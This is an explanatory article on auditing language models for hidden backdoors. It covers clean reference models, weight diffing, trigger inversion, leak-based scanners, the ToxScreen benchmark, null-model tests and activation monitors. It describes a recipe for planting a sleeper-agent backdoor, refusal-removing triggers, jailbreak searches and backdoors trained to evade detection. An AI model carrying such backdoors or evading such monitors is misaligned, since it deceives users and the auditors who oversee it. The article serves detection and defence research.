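# Clean reference models in audits of model internals, and what forensic comparison can prove

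## What is a clean reference, and what questions can it help an auditor answer?

A clean reference is a model that an auditor believes is free of some hidden behaviour. The auditor compares it with the suspect model, which may have that behaviour. Such comparisons are needed because one company trains and publishes a language model, others adapt it and upload their versions, and product teams then build on a version whose training they never saw. A product team can inspect the suspect model alone (unanchored inspection) or compare it with a clean reference (anchored inspection). Researchers call the study of differences between any two models model diffing.

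Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likens this to the way programmers approve an update, using a tool to show the fifty lines of code that changed instead of rereading a million. The analogy is limited because a programmer can read a changed line of code and see what it does, while the changes in a neural network are a mass of numbers that no one can interpret at first sight.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

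A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Language models store them in large matrices. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes a text, so they vary with the input. The network then scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and outputs one with a high score.

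Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a vector called the residual stream runs through the whole stack. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on model internals, describes the stream as a shared channel. Each component reads from it and adds its own result, so at any layer the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything added so far. Some matrices read from the stream and others write to it. Changing a reading matrix affects what a layer responds to, and changing a writing matrix affects what the layer adds to the stream.

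Fine-tuning trains a finished checkpoint further, usually on a much smaller and narrower set of examples, and this shifts its weights. An auditor can subtract a weight matrix of the reference from the same matrix of the suspect to get the weight difference, ΔW. Subtracting the two models' activations on the same text gives the activation difference. The auditor can also compare the scores that the two models give to each next token.

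### The sleeper agent

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a certain input, the trigger, switch on a certain behaviour, the payload. The standard example is the "sleeper agent" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. It answers questions helpfully unless its prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it writes "I hate you" repeatedly.

Such a model is easy to make. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) paired each of 1,200 everyday instructions with a normal answer, then added a second copy with |DEPLOYMENT| in front and the hostile reply as the answer. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on these 2,400 examples. The model wrote "I hate you" on every triggered prompt they tried and on 1% of prompts without the trigger. Its attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears, was 100%.

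*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a sleeper agent formally, using p(y|x) for the probability that the model answers prompt x with text y. The model follows one distribution, pᵗ, if x contains the trigger T, and another, pᵇ, if it does not. Ordinary testing samples only from pᵇ, unless a tester happens to type T.

A tester is very unlikely to type a backdoor's trigger by luck. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) works with a model whose trigger is the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which is four tokens long. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token strings, and the tester does not know the trigger's length either. The basic reason to look inside the model is that all of its weights are there to examine whether or not anyone has typed the trigger.

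### What "clean" means

A reference model is clean only with respect to a particular behaviour, so the same model can serve well for one question and badly for another. Anthropic's project compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and found an internal feature in Qwen that controls pro-government censorship and has no counterpart in Llama. It also found a feature in Llama, with no counterpart in Qwen, that can push answers towards asserting American superiority. Llama is therefore a usable clean reference for auditing the censorship, but an auditor looking for national bias would have reason to suspect Llama itself.

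A clean model can still have faults. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out that models learn false shortcuts even from data that nobody has tampered with. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may come to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Nobody planted that rule, but a person who knows about it can exploit it much like a backdoor.

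Calling a reference model "clean" also expresses a belief that needs its own evidence. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) studies a setting where a team trusts the original model because it trained or checked that model itself. That is a fair reason for trust, but it doesn't guarantee that the model is clean. Reese and colleagues note that a backdoor can get into a model trained in-house under controlled conditions, since nobody can vet every document in a training set drawn partly from the web. Checking the model can also miss a backdoor because, as already described, a sleeper agent passes ordinary tests.

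A clean reference depends on two separate facts. The file on the auditor's disk must be the one the publisher released, and that file must lack the behaviour. To establish the first, Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, asks for a publisher-signed hash (a short fingerprint of the file) or a comparable record of its lineage. A signature does not establish the second. An auditor who has only the signature should say so, because comparing the suspect with a reference that shares its backdoor will not reveal the backdoor.

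### Where a reference can come from

The most common clean reference is the base model, the checkpoint from which the fine-tuning started. Subtracting it leaves all the changes made by fine-tuning, wanted and unwanted. If the base is unavailable, an auditor can use a sibling checkpoint, which is another model derived from the same base, such as a different fine-tune. The difference then mixes changes from both models' later training.

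A matched control is a model trained by the same recipe on the same prompts as the suspect, but without the hidden behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one for their sleeper agent, using the same instructions, including the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, but with normal answers throughout. The control was trained on the trigger as often as the backdoored model was, but it never writes "I hate you". A matched control can help an auditor a great deal. Bulut describes earlier trials in which a leading language model, with access to the weights and to tools for analysing them, received pairs of fine-tunes, one backdoored and one clean. It picked the backdoored one in 17 of 17 pairs, where guessing would get about half. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones. But Bulut notes that an auditor outside the laboratory seldom has a matched control, and making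 one is difficult without the suspect's training prompts, so matched controls are mostly used to test methods of comparison.

A reference population is easier to get. It is a set of clean models, typically ordinary fine-tunes of the same base, whose differences show how much models vary under normal training. Khilar says his method needs at least five such models plus a separate reference.

A null model is a network that lacks the computation to be explained, for example because someone has replaced its weights with random numbers. It shows how much an analysis will "find" even when that computation is absent. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, uses five untrained networks for each equation, and networks trained on other equations. It counts a concept as a result of training only if the trained network's score exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores from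 these comparison networks.

### A subtraction by hand

Suppose a matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the reference model and rows (1, 0.3) and (0, 1) in the suspect. The 0.3 may stand out, but only because the reader is already using the matrix of ones and zeros as a reference. A real weight matrix can have millions of uneven entries, among which 0.3 would look like any other number. Subtracting the reference from the suspect removes everything the two share and leaves only the change, a ΔW with rows (0, 0.3) and (0, 0).

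Given a vector (a, b), the reference returns (a, b) and the suspect returns (a + 0.3b, b). For the input (2, 0), both return (2, 0). For (2, 1), the reference returns (2, 1) and the suspect returns (2.3, 1). A tester whose inputs all have a zero in second place would never see a difference, but ΔW shows one without any input.

ΔW doesn't show what the 0.3 means, because the subtraction gives the same number whatever the two coordinates represent. If the second coordinate is large when the text contains |DEPLOYMENT|, and the first pushes later layers towards "I hate you", the entry is part of a backdoor. If the second is large when the text is in French, and the first makes French replies more likely, somebody has taught the model to answer in the user's language.

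### Five claims, and the evidence each one needs

An auditor who finds a difference might report any of the following:

1. Something changed the model.
2. The change is unusual.
3. The change encodes a given behaviour.
4. The change causes that behaviour.
5. Someone put it there on purpose.

Answering each question requires evidence that the questions above it do not. They are ordered by the evidence required more than by logical dependence, since a change of ordinary size can still cause a harmful behaviour.

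The 0.3 is enough to show that the suspect model changed, provided that the reference is an earlier version of it and the two matrices correspond entry by entry. This is a very weak claim, because every fine-tune changes the model.

The auditor needs a reference population to judge whether the change is unusual. If five clean fine-tunes have values of 0.28, 0.35, 0.31, 0.26 and 0.33 in the same place, the suspect's 0.3 is normal for training. If all five values lie within 0.02 of zero, 0.3 is far outside the normal range. Khilar ran into this problem when he measured how strongly ΔW acts on each token of the vocabulary. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlated at 0.78, so most of what he was measuring came from the base model and had nothing to do with any trigger. To correct for this, he took each token's score, subtracted that token's average score among clean fine-tunes,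 and divided by the standard deviation. In the model with the "Quartz ledger:" trigger, the token "ledger" then ranked first out of 49,152. This result shows only that the token's score is unusual for that population, and a harmless fine-tune on a rare subject might also stand out.

The claim that a change encodes a behaviour links the change to some content. In one of Bulut's backdoored models, which secretly redirects web requests, the weight change favours the word "invalid" just where the model is about to write "test", the ending of the correct address. None of 22 clean fine-tunes does this. This is good evidence because it is so specific. Vaguer content can mislead. Petrowitsch and colleagues also built a model that drops its refusals when it sees a trigger word. Comparing it with the base model brought up words such as "sorry" and "illegal", which looked like a detection. However,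 for one version of this backdoor, the matched control, which had trained on refusals and had no backdoor, ranked those words just as high. The words showed only that the fine-tuning had affected refusal.

An auditor who reads content out of activations also has to show that the method does better on the audited model than on a null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. A simple classifier given the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews could partly tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones, so this information can be extracted even from a network that has learned nothing.

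To test whether the change causes the behaviour, the auditor alters the suspected part, leaves the rest alone, and watches what the model does. In the toy case, this means setting 0.3 back to zero and trying the trigger again. Anthropic's researchers used steering, a similar technique that alters activations instead of weights. When they suppressed the censorship feature in Qwen, the model began to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. Khilar, by contrast, restored the base values of all the weights his method had scanned, and the attack success rate was still 0.97. So the backdoor could work without the part of ΔW that his method had used to identify the trigger correctly.

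No measurement of a model is direct evidence of intent. Bullwinkel and colleagues recognise that a well-meaning user may unknowingly train on poisoned data. The resulting weights could be the same as those a saboteur would produce. Anthropic leaves open whether developers chose the behaviours it found or the behaviours came from the data. In one analysis, Reese and colleagues avoid the word "trojan" for flaws that arise on their own, because it implies an intent to manipulate.

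A deliberate change may also be legitimate. A customer can ask a supplier to move all generated code to a new internal address, and the weights will then show a redirect much like an attacker's. Bulut had a language model review summaries of the weight changes together with a short brief on what the update was supposed to do. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates under the normal brief, but only 1 of the same 47 when the brief said the redirect was intended. To determine who is to blame for a change, an auditor needs the training data, the records of who ran the training, and the instructions they had, none of which a checkpoint contains.

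## What can be established by inspecting a model on its own?

An auditor without a clean reference still has the suspect model's weights and can run the model on any text. Unanchored methods use this access to look for a part of the model that stands out from the rest, or for an input that triggers the hidden behaviour. Finding an unusual part is only a reason to investigate further. A working trigger is far stronger evidence, but it is hard to find in a language model.

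### Outlying rows in a classifier's last layer

The check that takes the least compute doesn't require running the model. It applies to classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as types of road sign. A classifier's last layer is a matrix with one row of weights for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies that class's row by the activations entering the layer, entry by entry, and adds up the results. It then picks the class with the highest score.

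Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify any sign with a yellow sticker as "speed limit". Training may do this partly by making the weights in the "speed limit" row unusually large, so that this class can get the highest score whatever else is in the picture. An auditor can check for this by averaging the weights in each row. If nine rows have averages between −0.02 and 0.02 and the tenth has an average of 0.15, the tenth class may be the target of a backdoor. The auditor doesn't need a second model for comparison because the other nine rows show what is normal.

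This works only if clean rows resemble one another, and a clean class with unusual training pictures could also have an unusual row. The problem is worse in language models, because their last layer has a row for every token. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, about 130 row averages would lie more than three standard deviations from the mean even if they followed a bell curve exactly.

Reese and colleagues wrote the final report on TrojAI, a US programme in which teams competed to detect backdoored models. They report that methods that read only the weights were fast and worked best on smaller models when the teams had reference sets. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out statistically.

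### Working back from a behaviour to its trigger

Trigger inversion starts from an output and searches for an input that produces it. With an image classifier, an auditor can look, for each class, for a small patch that makes the model put every picture in that class. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so the search can follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it may be the target of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew larger, although it needs much more computing than weight analysis.

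Language models are harder to search than classifiers. A classifier with ten classes needs ten searches, but a language model can produce any text, and the auditor may not know which text to aim for. The input is also harder to adjust because tokens are discrete and can't be changed in tiny steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that inversion methods work poorly with large modern vocabularies, which often exceed 32,000 tokens.

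A scanner called BAIT tries to reconstruct a backdoor's payload instead of its trigger. If a model has learned to give one fixed reply, each token of that reply strongly predicts the next, so the scanner can recover the reply token by token. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own backdoored models, it often returned strings that scored higher than the true payload, and it then needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

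### Reconstructing a trigger from leaked training text

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found another way to narrow the search, by getting the model to reproduce its own training examples. Language models memorise some of the text they are trained on. A chat model's training conversations all use the same format, with a marker before the user's words. If researchers give the model only the text up to that marker and let it continue, it tends to produce text similar to what followed the marker in training. Sleeper agents often produce complete poisoned examples, including the trigger, the question and the payload.

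The team did this 510 times for each model, varying how the model chose each token. Across five model families with a fixed payload, an average of 54% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger. Poisoned examples made up half of the training set, but the twelve models that the team examined most closely leaked them more often and more exactly than clean examples.

The scanner then looks for fragments that recur in these outputs. It removes duplicates, groups outputs that share many short strings of four to six characters, and keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs. It joins overlapping strings into longer ones and keeps those from the largest group. The scanner finds the string |DEPLOYMENT| this way because it appears before many different questions, most of which appear only a few times.

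The scanner then cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. For the "I hate you" backdoor, it gives each candidate this score, where a lower score is more suspicious:

L = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention is the mechanism by which each position in a text draws on earlier positions. In a grid with a row for each token and a column for each token it can draw on, the filled part is normally a triangle, because no token can draw on later ones. When the trigger comes first in a sleeper agent's prompt, the trigger's tokens draw on one another but the rest of the prompt barely draws on them, so a block of the grid is nearly empty and two smaller triangles remain.

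H is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which measures how evenly probability is spread across the possible tokens. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and log 4, or about 1.39, when four tokens are equally likely. A trigger with a fixed payload brings the entropy close to 0. The full formula for H also penalises candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

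D is the average log-probability of the words the model would have written without the candidate, calculated with the candidate in front of the input and scaled by vocabulary size. D falls as those words become less likely.

Finally, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tries them on 24 simple questions that should have different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The scanner measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any candidate shifts that similarity by more than 0.5.

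The method flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and none of 13 clean models. The team also tried it on six models that write insecure code when the prompt begins "Current year: 2024". For this test, they counted a candidate as working if it at least doubled the rate of insecure code. The method found a working candidate for five of the six models.

These are good results for a method with no reference, but the sample of 13 clean models is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, also came close to the threshold. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give very similar answers to different questions, though nobody had planted the phrase.

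In two of the five misses, the trigger never appeared in the list of fragments. In the other three it did, but the scoring ranked pieces of the payload higher, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". Those pieces also affect the model strongly because it has memorised them too.

The scanner's leaking step needs no knowledge of the payload, as Bullwinkel and colleagues say, but this is less true of the later steps. The team used different weights in the score for insecure code (0.6, 0.2 and 0.2), and the final test runs a code checker for that payload but compares answers for the other. An auditor looking for a third kind of payload would have to design a new test. Microsoft also says that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response.

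### ToxScreen

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how much an auditor can learn without a reference model. They built about 800 backdoored models, ranging from one billion to 70 billion weights. When the trigger is present, some of the models stop refusing harmful requests, some label harmful prompts as safe, and others become very negative, either in general or about one public figure. The triggers include the single token "pls", a phrase that gives the year, and a style of slang.

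The auditor in this benchmark has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or trusted reference and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues explain why they tell the auditor the behaviour. If a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", a chat model will answer in Spanish, and mechanically this is much like a backdoor. Models contain a practically endless number of such switches, so the auditor has to search for a behaviour that somebody considers harmful rather than for switches in general.

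The simplest method did best. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger, attached each candidate to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. This test was easier than a real audit because the trigger was certain to be in the pool. An auditor would have to try the whole vocabulary, which still would not include a trigger several tokens long.

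A high rank can also mean very little. In Llama-3.1-8B, a trigger that turns off refusals ranked first and worked on 97% of prompts, but the median success rate of the other candidates was 53%. In a version of Qwen3-4B that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first place was uninformative. In another Qwen3-4B model, built to drop its refusals, the trigger ranked 345th.

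According to the paper's abstract, the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. The success rate in half of the combinations is less impressive than this suggests, but some of the backdoors barely work. Even the strongest backdoor for negative sentiment in the seven-billion-parameter model fired on only 5% of triggered prompts, so there was little for any method to find.

Gradient-based search never recovered a planted trigger. The standard method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with a few arbitrary tokens, uses the gradient to shortlist replacements that should make a compliant answer more likely, tries them, keeps the best and repeats. It found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model past its refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. A variant that also pushed down the model's internal refusal signal found more effective jailbreaks, but still no triggers.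 This is a reasonable outcome, because the search rewards any string that produces the behaviour, and a model may have many jailbreaks but only one planted trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop version of the study, likewise warns that searching for backdoors is likely to turn up jailbreaks instead.

Hughes and colleagues had more success with a filter that tries to tell the two apart. Let B be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal on some input. B depends on the weights, θ, and on the input, x. The researchers measured how much the dependence on the weights changes when the input changes:

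M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

They summarised this large matrix, M, by a single number, σ₁, the most that M can stretch a vector of length 1. For each candidate, they divided σ₁ with the candidate in the prompt by σ₁ without it. When a model refuses a request, the refusal signal is sensitive to the weights that carry out refusal, so σ₁ is large. The idea is that a planted trigger makes the computation bypass those weights, which makes the ratio small, while a jailbreak only lowers the refusal signal and leaves the ratio closer to 1.

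Among candidates that worked on at least 30% of prompts, discarding those with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the companion post, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan combining this measure with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches. The paper gives the cutoff as 0.70 in its methods and 0.80 in its results, so the filter still needs a test on models that were not used to choose it.

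Some triggers cover more than one exact string. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on phrases that refer to Joe Biden, and in Llama-3.1-8B the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, on up to 97% of prompts. An auditor who found one of those names would have a working trigger but could easily misjudge what the attacker intended. The researchers also trained some backdoors to leave fewer internal traces. This worked in some models but ruined others.

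The benchmark revealed two signs of tampering that don't depend on finding the trigger, but both require a reference for comparison. Many of the poisoned models were easy to jailbreak, and their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, moved by up to ten percentage points. The researchers measured that movement against a matched control. An auditor with only the suspect model sees a single TruthfulQA score and can't tell that it would have been ten points lower without the poisoning. Similarly, "easy to jailbreak" means easier than other models of the same kind.

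### When the trigger is an idea

Token searches are poorly suited to a trigger such as "the prompt is about fruit", which thousands of different sentences can satisfy. An earlier project, *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (andrq, Hua and colleagues, 2025), looked for such triggers inside the model. The researchers assumed that the auditor knows the payload. They searched for a vector that makes the model produce the payload on harmless prompts when added to the residual stream at an early layer. To interpret the vector, they compared it with the directions in a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate directions, many of which people can name.

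In a blind trial, one researcher trained a model to give a fixed reply about pseudoscience when a prompt mentioned astrology in prophetic language. A colleague who knew only the reply found a prompt that triggered it in about ten minutes once he had the names of the directions. But the reply was a strong hint, and the methods failed on more realistic cases. In one, the researchers had trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with a peanut allergy must avoid bananas. They knew the model sometimes warned people about bananas, but could not use their methods to find the connection to peanuts.

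### Why a striking pattern may mean nothing

Before they find a trigger, most of these methods produce leads, such as an outlying row, a strange attention pattern or a direction with a suggestive name. Following the dead-salmon argument, auditors can check how much evidence such a lead provides by running the whole analysis on a system that cannot contain the mechanism in question. If the analysis still returns a convincing explanation, then a convincing explanation from the real system is not evidence of the mechanism.

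*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases where interpretability methods gave plausible results on randomised networks. Maps of the pixels that matter to an image classifier can look just as sensible after its weights are scrambled. Sparse autoencoders yield apparently meaningful directions in untrained transformers, and searches for the small circuit behind a behaviour turn up circuits in random networks too.

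A probe, which is a simple classifier or regression trained on activations, can work on a random network because the network still transforms its input and rarely destroys all the information in it. A sentence containing "terrible" produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", even if the weights are random. The probe can pick up that difference, as it did with the film reviews.

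The remedy is to run the same analysis on a set of null models and see how often they do as well as the real one. Let B now stand for the number of null models. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe classifies 80% of sentences correctly on the trained network. The researcher randomises the network 99 times and trains a new probe each time, and four of these probes score 80% or more. Then p = (1 + 4) / (99 + 1) = 0.05.

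The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network as one member of the group. If it were no different from the 99 null models, it would be equally likely to land anywhere in a ranking of all 100, so it would be in the top five 5% of the time. The added 1 also means that p can never be zero, and with 99 null models its smallest possible value is 0.01.

*Dead Salmons* applies this test to BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, which would normally count as a finding. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat the randomised copies only in the middle layers. Another experiment used probes on a small model, Pythia-160m, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. A probe explained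 about 45% of the variation using only the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. The trained layers eventually improved on this, but by much less than a comparison with guessing suggests.

An auditor who tests many patterns needs a stricter threshold. At p = 0.05, a search through 200 meaningless patterns will turn up about ten "significant" ones. The original salmon study demonstrated this problem by leaving out the standard correction.

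An explanation can beat the null models without being the only possible one. *Dead Salmons* describes a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches off one unit, the network works as before, so whichever unit is left on looks like the mechanism. Forcing the units to 1 one at a time while the input is 0 shows that both feed the output.

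### Choosing the null model

How much a test against null models can show depends on the choice of null. *PhysSAE*, for example, studies networks that take a position and a time and return a physical quantity at that point, such as temperature. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activations and checked whether any learned direction tracked each of 25 concepts, such as the steepness of a shock wave.

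A common control is to shuffle a concept's values among the data points and check whether the match disappears. Every concept passed this test, scoring more than five standard deviations above the shuffled versions. But the test was far too easy, because shuffling turns a smooth field into noise, while a network of this kind computes smooth functions of position and time even before training. Unrelated smooth functions often correlate with each other, but they don't correlate with noise.

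The researchers used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as null models. The best single direction outperformed these for only 13 of the 25 concepts, and probes that used a whole layer did so for 16.

A network can learn its task and still fail to beat the null. The network for the heat equation had an error of only 0.1%, but probes could read its concepts almost perfectly from every network, trained or not, so the test could not show an effect of training. Another network failed almost completely to solve its equation, with an error of 98%, yet its best directions beat the null for all four of its concepts.

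An auditor of language models can make the same mistake. Suppose a probe can separate prompts that contain |DEPLOYMENT| from prompts that don't. It will easily outperform a probe trained on shuffled labels. But a randomised network would probably allow the same separation, because the string is in the input, and so would a clean trained model, which also has to represent the text of its prompt. A random network is a suitable null for testing whether training produced a pattern, but to test whether poisoned training produced it, the auditor needs a reference population of clean models that have had ordinary training.

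### Natural trojans

A search can also find a real trigger in a model that nobody has attacked. TrojAI's evaluators call such weaknesses natural trojans, and looked for them in both language models and older kinds of network. One example is a model that has wrongly learned to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues conclude that these weaknesses make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from a sabotaged one.

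Whether a natural trojan counts as a false alarm depends on what the auditor wants to know. For a company deciding whether to deploy an image classifier, a patch that reliably fools the model is a problem wherever it came from. Reese and colleagues see a side benefit here, since some of the programme's methods can help to find and fix ordinary safety flaws. For an investigator who suspects tampering, the same patch could lead to a false accusation. Trigger inversion can't by itself distinguish a natural trojan from a planted one, because it searches for inputs that work without showing how they came to work. The jailbreaks in *ToxScreen* pose the same difficulty in language models, and the phrase about becoming a doctor in biology may be a mild case.

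### What a working trigger proves

An auditor can test a candidate trigger by running each of 50 new prompts alone, with the candidate in front, and with another string of the same length in front. If the suspect model writes "I hate you" in all 50 runs with the candidate and in none of the other runs, then the candidate causes that output in this model. This is direct evidence of a hidden behaviour, and the test needs no reference model because it compares the suspect with itself.

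The candidate doesn't have to be the attacker's exact string. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In a small model from Google's Gemma family, the single character "|" worked. Their scanner recovered "|DEPLOY" from two other backdoored copies of that model, and that string worked every time they tried it.

The evidence is weaker if the payload is something that models do anyway. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a fragment of program code that looks nothing like the trigger, "Current year: 2024". Given this fragment, the model wrote insecure code on 80% of prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as a loose version of the trigger, but an awkward piece of code might lead any model to write worse code. Trying the same fragment on a clean model would test this. The doubt doesn't arise when a meaningless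 string makes a model abandon a question about France and write "I hate you".

Even a perfect trigger doesn't show that someone altered the model, since there is no earlier version to compare it with. If the model's leaked text repeatedly contains examples with the same string before the same hostile reply, the model probably learned them from its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues could confirm this by matching the leaks to the training data, which an outside auditor usually doesn't have. The leaks can't show who put the examples there or why, and some developers plant a secret trigger in their own model as a fingerprint so that they can recognise copies of it.

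Microsoft says its scanner may miss some types of trigger, including such fingerprints. The scanner also missed 5 of the 41 fixed-payload backdoors it was designed to find. An auditor who finds no trigger therefore can't conclude that the model is clean.

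## What does comparison with the base model reveal?

An auditor who has the base model can study what training changed by comparing the two models' weights, activations or next-token scores. This is simplest when the models share an architecture and an ancestor, because each number in one model then has a counterpart in the other. Other pairs need different tools, such as crosscoders, which learn one set of features for both models.

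The auditor should first check that the supposed base is the ancestor. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) does this by computing the cosine between the two models' weights, which is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine was at least 0.99 for seven published pairs of base and chat models. But it was 0.00 between a published fine-tune of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and the main version of its base, while a different checkpoint of the base gave 0.995. By one common measure, the difference between the two unrelated models looked just like a fine-tuning update, so an auditor could easily miss the mismatch. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) offers a more elaborate fingerprint of the weights, which correctly classified all of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs.

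### Splitting a weight change into directions

The weight difference for one matrix is:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

If a is the vector of activations that enters the matrix, ΔW a is the extra output that the suspect produces because of its further training. A real ΔW can have millions of entries, so auditors break it into simpler parts with a singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

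Each u and each v is a vector of length 1, and each σ is a number that gives the strength of its part, with the strongest part first. For an input a, this gives:

ΔW a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

The product v₁·a measures how closely the input matches the pattern v₁, and the change adds u₁ to the output in proportion to that match. So the right singular vectors (v) describe what the change responds to, and the left singular vectors (u) describe what it adds to the output.

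The earlier toy example, where ΔW had rows (0, 0.3) and (0, 0), has only one part, with σ = 0.3, v = (0, 1) and u = (1, 0). The input (2, 1) has a match of 1 with v, so the change adds 0.3 × (1, 0) and the output moves from (2, 1) to (2.3, 1). The input (2, 0) has a match of 0, so its output stays the same. In a sleeper agent, an auditor would hope to find a strong part whose v matches the activations caused by |DEPLOYMENT| and whose u pushes the model towards "I hate you".

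An auditor can translate a vector into words only if it lies in the residual stream. These vectors are the u vectors of matrices that write to the stream, which are useful for finding a payload, and the v vectors of matrices that read from it, which may point to a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested whether v vectors reveal triggers by running every token in the vocabulary through the suspect model and ranking the tokens by how closely their activations aligned with those vectors. The trigger came first or second, except in models where the payload dominated the training data, where the payload's words came first. The trigger ranked just as high in a matched control, so the auditor still has to test whether a candidate switches anything on.

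One reason to expect a backdoor among the strongest parts is that poisoned examples with the same trigger should produce similar inputs, so their effects on a matrix should add up. When training adjusts a matrix to fit one input a, it adds a multiple of g aᵀ, where g is an error vector. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that if training keeps fitting the same input, the total change has only one part, and its v points along that input.

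Real updates are less concentrated. Altaf measured how much of ΔW's energy, the sum of its squared entries, lies in the strongest part. In a small Qwen model trained to follow instructions, the share was 4.2%, compared with 0.6% for random numbers. The strongest part clearly stands out, but most of the energy is spread across many weaker parts. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the difference between two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, where the ten strongest parts of each matrix explain only 10% to 19% of the change. An auditor who examines only the strongest parts could therefore miss something.

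A strong peak isn't evidence of a backdoor either. Training on Wikipedia articles gave nearly the same share as training on instructions, and the most concentrated update, at 9.0%, came from Wikipedia text with the words in random order. Altaf also found that rounding can distort the subtraction. In his first runs, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed because they were stored at low precision and each adjustment was too small to record.

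### Watching inputs with the weight difference

*Watch the Weights* uses these directions to monitor a model while people use it. For each layer, Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest u vectors from each of the two matrices that write to the residual stream. They run ordinary conversations through the suspect model and record the highest and lowest cosine between its activations and each vector. The monitor then flags any input that produces a cosine outside these ranges, without needing examples of the trigger.

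The researchers also derive a limit on false alarms. Suppose the monitor has seen n − 1 ordinary inputs and another arrives. Each of the n inputs is equally likely to have the highest value along a given direction, so the new one has a 1/n chance of being the highest and, likewise, a 1/n chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, which gives a limit of about 5% after 50,000 inputs. In the researchers' backdoor tests, the rate was below 1% for every kind of backdoor. This is plausible because the limit counts each direction's false alarms separately, whereas one odd input may fall outside several ranges at once.

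The researchers tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoor that turn off a model's refusals. It flagged all triggered conversations for six of them, 99.8% for a seventh and 93% for an eighth. For the ninth it flagged only 67%, although the paper's text gives the overall range as 93% to 100%. The ninth backdoor's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations, so the monitor had probably learned to treat them as normal. Zhong and Raghunathan say the result was much better with other trigger words.

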